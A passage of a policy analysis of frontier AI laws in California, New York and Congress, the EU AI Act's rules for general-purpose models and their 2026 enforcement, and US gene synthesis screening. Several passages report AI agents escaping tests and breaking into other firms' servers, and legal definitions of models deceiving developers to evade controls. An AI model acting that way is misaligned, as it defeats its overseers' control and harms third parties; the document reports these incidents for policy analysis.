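| Risk from internal use | Covered by the general safety plan | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Added |

Wiener kept the 10^26 threshold, although Newsom had complained the year before about judging models by their size. The revenue test makes the law depend even more on size. This suggests that Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 mattered less to him than the bill's duties or the companies' opposition to them. Experts he had chosen himself might also have reassured him.

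*California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes SB 53 as a step back from direct mandates towards transparency. The difference is clearest in the safety plan. A company with a poor plan could have broken the law under SB 1047 by failing to take reasonable care. SB 53 lets a company choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards, which it must then publish and follow. The company can loosen them later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

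SB 53 also defines an incident much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Suppose a company's AI agents escape from a test and break into another firm's servers, but nobody is hurt, roughly as happened in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the episode demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires one only if the damage is catastrophic, or if the model deceived its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

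SB 53 sets much smaller penalties than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $100 million in computing could have been fined $10 million, and $30 million for a repeat violation. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that can be fined. Developers with revenue below $500 million must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they fail to. This would include a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell yet.

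The whistleblower section is stronger than the rest. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and need only show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. But the section covers few people. An engineer with no responsibility for safety who happens to find a problem has to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

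### New York's RAISE Act

New York similarly scaled back its bill after the legislature had passed it. Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the sponsors agreed to amendments, which the legislature adopted in early 2026.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As amended, in effect from January 2027 | Result |
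|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Changed to match California |
| Safety plan | Written protocol, published with redactions | Published framework close to SB 53's | Weakened |
| Unsafe release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Survived |
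| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |
| Supervision | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Added |

OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the New York law when Hochul signed it, while asking for a federal one. Its short reporting deadline and new office go further than California's law. Neither law kept the ban on unsafe releases, which would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous to sell.

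Newsom had hoped that other states would copy SB 53. In his signing statement he called it a blueprint, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's amendments suggest that one state's law can also limit how strict other states' laws are. Once the largest state had a law that companies could accept, Hochul could point to it when anyone asked for stricter rules.

### Illinois and the return of audits

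Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. By that September, the office of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the US House, counted Illinois, California and New York among the states with frontier safety laws, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Two California bills that carried over from 2025 into the 2026 session dealt with who should check the companies' claims. One, AB 1405, came from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that analysed SB 53. It proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, to which anyone could report an auditor's misconduct. It didn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor, so the register would matter only if another law or a customer demanded an audit.

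SB 813, a more ambitious bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI models. As introduced, it would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this form of regulation, sponsored the bill. The idea appeals to companies because certification would limit their liability. Its weakness is that certifiers would compete for business from the companies they judge, so a lenient one might attract more clients. The state could withdraw a lenient certifier's licence, but leniency is hard to detect when the harm in question is rare.

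Large AI companies no longer oppose outside checks in principle. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley in Congress, told Saxena's audience in September 2026 that both the large developers and the safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. Only a year before, Wiener had given up mandatory audits to get SB 53 passed.

### The moratorium and other attempts at preemption

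Federal preemption would reduce the effect of these state laws. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, where the final version tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. He agreed on a five-year compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect musicians and children, but she abandoned it within a day or so and moved to strike the moratorium entirely.

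The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 for Senator Marsha Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. The margin overstates the opposition, because senators had little to gain by defending the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. It also makes any one group's contribution hard to see. State attorneys general, Republican governors, children's charities and unions had all objected to the moratorium. AI safety groups were part of that coalition, but most of its members had other concerns.

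In November, Republicans were circulating new language to the same effect, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to put it in the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out.

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws.

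*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither a president nor the commission can cancel a state's law. That is broadly right, since an agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress, but a lawsuit can still change a state's behaviour. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems. Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law that year, although the industry had asked for a veto.

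The case for a single national rule is partly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's own assumptions.

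The association's count of laws is better evidence. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, and a company that operates nationwide has an interest in not tracking them all. However, very few of them concern catastrophic risk, and New York's amendments had already brought its frontier law close to California's, so the patchwork of laws on this subject was small.

### The federal bills of 2026

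On 4 June 2026 Trahan and Obernolte, who chairs a House task force on AI, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have put versions of the state frontier laws into federal law and strengthened CAISI. In return, states would have lost the power for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban, to regulate how companies build AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the ban would cover a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another California law on watermarks.

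Safety groups rejected the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, on the day the draft was released, that one group thought it did too little against the "dangers of advanced AI". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group in Washington, ran advertisements against Trahan that focused on preemption and left out the draft's safety provisions.

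In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht called this a mistake, or at least a bet with a large downside. He liked the draft and thought it offered real gains for safety. In his account, the groups expected better terms as the public grew more worried about AI. They had also committed themselves to the coalition that beat the moratorium, whose unions and child-safety campaigners would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on catastrophic risk. He feared that the advertisements would deter politicians who wanted to try a compromise, but he conceded that the draft was probably never going to pass.

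The sponsors split the package into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The rules on catastrophic risk went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 53 and Biden's revoked order. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists duties that grow with the size of the developer, including published information about models, plans for managing risk, independent audits and incident reports. The audit requirement goes beyond SB 53. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*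 (2026) calls the bill the strongest set of rules yet proposed at federal level. That overlooks the permit scheme of 2024, unless the comparison is limited to bills introduced in Congress.

The original FRONTIER Act also barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the areas in which the state laws had made progress. This could have prevented a legislature from adding the audits missing from SB 53.

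After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan rewrote that clause. Her outline of 19 November proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. So the safety groups' gamble on better terms has partly succeeded. But it may have lost them the support of the bill's leading Republican, Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes by the end of November. Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

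A floor would also leave courts to decide which law is "more protective" when, for example, a state has a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. In November the National Governors Association proposed a different approach, with governors of both parties asking Congress to deal with risks of national scope and leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. That would suit most states, but it would leave the risks covered by SB 53 to the federal government.

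Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, also thinks catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a federal matter, but he plans to reintroduce his own bill on safety protocols and whistleblowers because Congress hasn't acted. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed ban (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The AI Kill Switch Act, another 2026 federal bill, addressed AI shutdown, a subject California had dropped after the veto of SB 1047.

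### What the new Congress could pass over a veto

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these bills. It had passed narrower laws that touch on AI, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. No federal statute requires a frontier developer to write a safety plan, report an incident or undergo an audit.

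The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be more receptive. Lau and colleagues give Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The new members include Wiener, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democrats expand House control as more midterm races called*. But Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and a bill needs two-thirds of each chamber to survive his veto.

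| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11, a quarter of them |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | At most 31, fewer than a fifth of them |

The Senate is therefore the harder chamber for an override. Even assuming that every Democrat would agree is optimistic. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdiction.

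Rob Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. He thinks an AI bill could get 60 Senate votes, but that Congress is unlikely to override a veto of strong rules at present levels of concern. He expects large majorities for making companies protect their models from theft and for tighter export controls on China. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress and "kill switches", though he sees signs that these might get two-thirds. His low estimate for strong rules is more believable because he wants much more than these measures, including a slowdown in development.

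His optimistic list is less certain. He relies partly on polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want safety rules kept even if they slow AI down. But Republican senators also have to consider a president who opposes such rules, and few voters choose a senator on this issue alone.

Chip controls have the best chance of becoming law, because they can go into the annual defence bill. After a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China, the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding chip restrictions to the bill. Presidents rarely want to reject it. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, over matters unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. A safety rule attached to the same bill would have similar protection if negotiators from both parties agreed to include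 it.

A realistic forecast for 2027 is that Congress passes modest rules on security, whistleblowers and perhaps incidents as part of a larger bill. The FRONTIER Act's audits might pass with Obernolte's support but would struggle without it. A federal ban on unsafe releases, like those Newsom and Hochul refused, is very unlikely to get 67 Senate votes.

### Binding law, or rules that companies could accept

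Supporters can fairly say that the movement helped to win binding law. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, misleading the public about it or hiding a critical incident. No earlier American statute imposed such fines. Before SB 53, a company that abandoned a published promise risked little except bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had deceived consumers.

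One counterargument is that each company writes most of its own commitments. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards and doesn't require outside checks, and its penalty is small for any company it applies to. The provisions that could have forced a company to act against its own judgement were dropped between 2024 and 2025: the release ban, the audits, the shutdown requirement and the suits for damages.

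On a more sceptical account, the movement won only disclosure rules that companies could accept. The text of SB 53 supports this. Its findings state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and the law lets a company meet its transparency duty with a document it publishes anyway, such as a model's system card. Anthropic supported the bill before it passed, and OpenAI and Meta commented favourably after Newsom signed it.

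Trade associations opposed SB 53 even after Wiener had narrowed it, and parts of the industry spent the next year asking the federal government to override laws like it. That effort is hard to explain if the rules imposed no burden, unless the associations were worried about the other 1,100 state bills or what California might require next. Those worries probably explain most of the opposition and lobbying, since CCIA's documented fights in 2026 were over Connecticut's much broader law and preemption in general.

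The reports on internal use are harder to dismiss as a formality because they give the state information about models the public has never seen. System cards usually do not cover these models until release. A company's lawyers also have a reason to read its published framework once the company has to follow it.

The sceptical account describes the content of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act better, though it understates their legal force. Both sides' evidence puts SB 53 at the fourth of the six stages, a law that binds somebody. How much it requires of companies depends on what they wrote in their frameworks and whether California's attorney general is willing to sue.

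## European Union rules for general-purpose AI: amendments and lobbying records

The European Union adopted binding duties for developers of general-purpose AI models in 2024, over a year before California enacted SB 53. These duties take up one short chapter of the AI Act, which mostly regulates how businesses and public bodies use AI. Groups with ties to effective altruism asked for such rules early and repeatedly. Judging by the drafting history, however, the movement deserves less credit than a list of its requests would suggest, because some of its sharpest critics asked for such rules too.

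### From an exemption to binding duties

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A model like GPT-3 had no single purpose because customers could adapt it to either task. The Mozilla Foundation later pointed out that the draft in effect exempted developers of such models from several requirements. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared the attempts to fix this to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

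The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, responded within four months. In the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, it asked lawmakers to account for AI's future risks as well as its present ones. According to a *Literature note on Future of Life*, FLI's examples included an existing problem, GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with shootings and bombs.

The Council, which represents the member states, drafted the first amendment, an Article 52a on general-purpose systems, in November 2021 under Slovenia's presidency. Selling such a system would not make the seller subject to the Act, and a customer who put it to a regulated use would take on the duties. The article was closer to an exemption than a rule, but it gave advocates a text to amend. A writer on the EA Forum welcomed it in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* because it put the regulation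 of general AI "on the table".

France took over the presidency in January 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) records that France was reviewing governments' comments on the article while European Parliament committees proposed their own amendments. According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), FLI wanted the Act to cover general-purpose systems by default and to make their creators share responsibility for safety with the European companies that used them.

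The French draft reversed the Slovenian one by requiring developers whose systems might serve high-risk uses to meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems. The Council's final position, adopted in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, kept this requirement but left the details to the Commission. It also exempted developers who ruled out high-risk uses in good faith.

Parliament went further in June 2023 with Article 28b, which covered foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. It would have required developers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to involve independent experts.

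### The resistance of France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, negotiators for the three institutions were close to a compromise that would have placed stricter duties on the most powerful models, when France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper, they proposed regulating uses of AI and leaving the models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Developers would publish "model cards" describing what their models could do.

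France and Germany each had an AI company to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral, had been France's digital minister. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, FLI called an exemption for foundation models "a dangerous misstep" and voluntary codes a weak substitute for law. Parliament's negotiators, who had a vote on the outcome, also refused to give up binding rules.

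In the deal of December 2023, Parliament got duties enforced by fines, while the three governments got lighter rules for most models, relief for open-source developers, and a code of practice as the usual way to comply. By outside estimates, no Mistral or Aleph Alpha model had come near the amount of computing at which the strictest duties began.

### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk, which the Act defines as the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

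Article 51 presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order, signed less than six weeks before the deal. GPT-4 was probably already over the European threshold.

A provider whose model crosses the computing threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model is less capable than expected for the amount of computing used, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because it has very many users. Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model from theft. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (EU Reporter, 2025).

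### Requests in the lobbying records

The EU Transparency Register is a public database in which lobby groups declare their interests, spending and meetings with senior Commission officials. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is registered under number 787064543128-10. Uuk writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that FLI's European priorities are beneficial AI and limits on autonomous weapons. The register is good evidence of access to officials, but it usually lists only the subject of each meeting. It is weakest on the November 2023 dispute, because national ministries do not report their meetings to it.

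Industry had far more access to senior Commission officials than civil society did. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of business lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that these officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Those 12 meetings were for all of civil society, including FLI, digital rights groups and consumer bodies.

Position papers are more informative. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Proofing The AI Act* (2022) proposed amendments on many subjects besides general-purpose AI, including a right for the public to complain. The Future Society, a think tank that has received money from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, argued in September 2023 for tiered duties that increased with a model's capabilities.

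| Request from safety groups | Adopted text | Result | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI by default (FLI, 2022) | Article 53 | Granted | AI Now Institute, Mozilla and others |
| Make developers share responsibility with their customers (FLI, 2022) | Articles 53 and 55 | Granted | The same groups, and many European businesses |
| Let people complain to a regulator (FLI, 2022) | Article 85 | Granted | Consumer and digital rights groups |
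| Set stricter duties for the most capable models (The Future Society, 2023) | Articles 51 and 55 | Granted | Several governments |
| Use binding rules, not voluntary codes (FLI, 2023) | Articles 53, 55 and 101 | Granted, with a code as one way to comply | Parliament's negotiators |

Companies' requests were nearly as successful. In September 2022, OpenAI gave EU officials a paper, later obtained by Time magazine, in which the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Google and Microsoft wanted the heaviest duties to fall on firms that chose to use AI for high-risk purposes.

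| Request from companies | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default (OpenAI) | Separate chapter for models; the high-risk rules depend on use | Granted |
| Put the heaviest duties on whoever applies a model to a high-risk use (Google, Microsoft) | Article 25 does this, but Articles 53 and 55 also bind the developer | Partly granted |
| Regulate uses and leave models alone (Mistral, Aleph Alpha) | Articles 53 and 55 | Refused |
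| Lighten the rules for open-source developers (GitHub, Hugging Face) | Article 53, except for systemic-risk models | Partly granted |

### When several groups ask for the same thing

The EU met all five requests from FLI or its close allies in the first table, but the table may overstate their influence because others also wanted general-purpose AI regulated. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief asking the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI. Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of effective altruism, helped lead the brief, and more than 50 organisations and individuals signed in support. By then ChatGPT had also made the gap in the Commission's draft obvious to legislators.

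A match between a group's request and the final law is evidence of influence only if the match would have been less likely without the group. Suppose that, after ChatGPT's release, the Act had a 90% chance of covering general-purpose models without FLI's influence and a 95% chance with it. Someone who thought it 50% likely that FLI had influence should raise that estimate to only about 51% on seeing that the final text covers these models. These figures are invented, but any two probabilities this close together would make the match similarly weak evidence.

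Lobbying groups can also copy from official drafts. FLI's 2022 amendments defined a general-purpose system as one that performs "generally applicable functions such as image/speech recognition". The Council's Slovenian draft had used nearly the same words months earlier, in November 2021, so the Council did not take them from FLI's amendments.

FLI raised general-purpose AI more than a year before ChatGPT, when few others in Brussels were interested, and may have helped keep it on the agenda. The compute threshold is more likely to have started in an advocate's paper, by Anderljung and his co-authors. However, they used 10^26 operations rather than the EU's 10^25, and the White House had made the idea well known by the time the EU adopted it.

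### The code of practice

The Act's duties are short and general, so the Commission had independent experts write a code that explains how to meet them. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups from September 2024 to July 2025, and nearly 1,000 participants commented. Three of the groups produced the safety and security chapter. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio the one on reducing them, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, the one on company governance. Anderljung was a vice-chair under Schaake.

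According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to take these steps:

1. Write a framework that states in advance what level of risk it will accept.
2. Assess each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
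3. Have independent outsiders test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified tester is available.
4. Release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable under the framework, and send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report explaining why.
5. Keep monitoring after release and report serious incidents, within two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

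As under SB 53, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. The main additions are outside testing and the report to the regulator. The AI Office must also decide who may do the testing, and the European Commission has held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators should be.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and demands that went beyond the Act. It must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

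### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. Even the €15 million limit is many times the $1 million maximum under SB 53.

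The European Commission first used these powers to send two sets of written questions. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the questions to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that is too late, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

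During the summer's hacking incidents, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped from tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews. On 6 November the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, told reporters that companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

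It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents, a question also raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes. Officials could answer that the companies failed to assess the risks properly, the argument that people familiar with the matter described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Companies would also find it harder to invoke the exemption for any model already on sale when it escaped.

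Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, it had still "only sent requests for information" and had announced no fines or model restrictions.

Limited staff may be one reason for the slow start. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, well under half the number of technical staff at Britain's institute. The Commission has outside help from a scientific panel of 60 experts, appointed in June. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can issue an alert by a simple majority, and an alert allows the Commission to investigate a model or designate it as a systemic risk.

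The movement is well represented on this panel. The European Commission names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Moës worked at The Future Society during the negotiations. *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*, in Corriere Comunicazioni, also lists Anderljung and Bengio as members. These members may influence how the Commission applies the rules more than anyone influenced the wording, though only the Commission can impose a fine.

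Safety groups outside government are also pressing for action. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November, The Future Society and two other groups urged EU leaders to use every available power, up to removing models from the market, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They also wanted officials to check companies' claims about computing and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

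### Whether distant risks displaced present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that campaigns on automated decisions, thinks the focus on long-term AI risks is misplaced. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that these risks deserve attention but object to how longtermists weigh them. Longtermists reason that preventing extinction protects almost endless future generations, so even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people now. The probability comes from polls of experts about something that has never happened. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that longtermist reasoning draws money and political attention away from discrimination and other present harms, and that it suits AI companies because a distant catastrophe does not threaten their profits.

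The critics' main example of political influence is a fellow in the US Senate, and their criticism fits the AI Act poorly. Six of the Act's 113 articles cover general-purpose models, while 44 cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. The Act bans social scoring, and since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking that ban as 7% of turnover, compared with 3% for a developer that ignores a systemic risk.

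The timing of the rules is better evidence for AlgorithmWatch's position. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but the EU postponed most high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). People whom hiring systems reject unfairly must therefore wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. But safety groups did not obtain that delay. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules, and they got a delay only for the high-risk ones.

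The criticism is strongest against the code of practice. Its first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The final list has only the four dangers above, three of which are long-standing concerns of the AI safety field. Companies must still consider threats to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to conclude that their model poses none. A draft in March 2025 introduced this change. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission, but the chairs kept the change.

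## Biosecurity policy: gene synthesis screening, national strategies and pandemic funding

From October 2027, American researchers who receive federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified sellers. Groups funded by effective altruist donors pressed for this rule, but scientists and health officials had proposed screening long before those donors arrived. In AI, the donors helped build the field from which governments later hired, but biosecurity already had agencies, advisory boards and experienced specialists, so it is harder to tell what their money added there. The movement's largest biosecurity campaign in Congress sought about $30 billion for pandemic prevention and won almost none of it.

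### Voluntary screening before 2023

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies online, and some make it themselves with benchtop machines. Before shipping, sellers that screen their orders check whether the sequence is linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer is a genuine researcher with a good reason to want it.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended screening guidelines in 2006, according to JCVI, a genomics research institute. Leading sellers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common checks. In 2010, the US health department (HHS) published its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, which asked sellers to screen but did not require it. The draft had received only 22 individual responses. Open Philanthropy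 hired its first full-time biosecurity employee in 2015.

Some early experts wanted screening to stay voluntary. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology moves on. But under a voluntary system, a seller could skip screening and undercut the others. Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told KPBS (2019) that genes were getting cheaper while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed, because a highly paid employee has to look into anything close to a match. A $10 check, for example, would add 1% to the price of a $1,000 gene but 10% to the price of a $100 one. Gronvall wanted the government to make federally funded researchers buy from sellers that followed the guidelines, so that screening would win customers instead of losing them.

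### From Biden's order to the policy of 2026

President Biden adopted this mechanism in his October 2023 executive order on AI. He directed the White House science office to write a screening framework, and agencies that fund life-science research to make compliance a condition of their grants. These instructions were in section 4, which RAND staff had worked on, so people with EA ties may have contributed to them. But anyone familiar with Gronvall's work could have suggested them.

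OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes it as a condition of federal research funding, so it bound buyers rather than sellers, and a company with no federally funded customers could ignore it. Sellers vouched for their own compliance. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* offered them a sample form and told researchers that the condition would probably apply to them from 26 April 2025.

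The framework survived President Trump's revocation of the Biden order in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the condition took effect, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave agencies 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order mainly concerned gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous and which many in the administration blamed for COVID-19. It also asked officials to propose, within 180 days, laws to cover work without federal funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Washington safety group, welcomed the request for legislation in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and urged the science office to approach Congress sooner.

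In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration promised to require all institutions with federal research funding to use sellers that screen, and to enforce this rather than rely on sellers' own statements. The plan had no legal force. The 90-day deadline passed in August without a new framework, and sources disagree about whether the old one still applies. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) treats its requirements as revoked. Yet Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, expected its next phase to begin on 13 October 2026 and complained that officials had not issued the promised guidance.

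The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out how it works:

1. NIST, the federal standards body, writes the screening standards, keeps the list of sequences of concern, and tests screening software and sellers.
2. A seller that wants certification must put orders through verified software, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
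3. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified sellers only. The machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
4. A researcher who breaks the rule can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. One person's violation can count against a whole institution.

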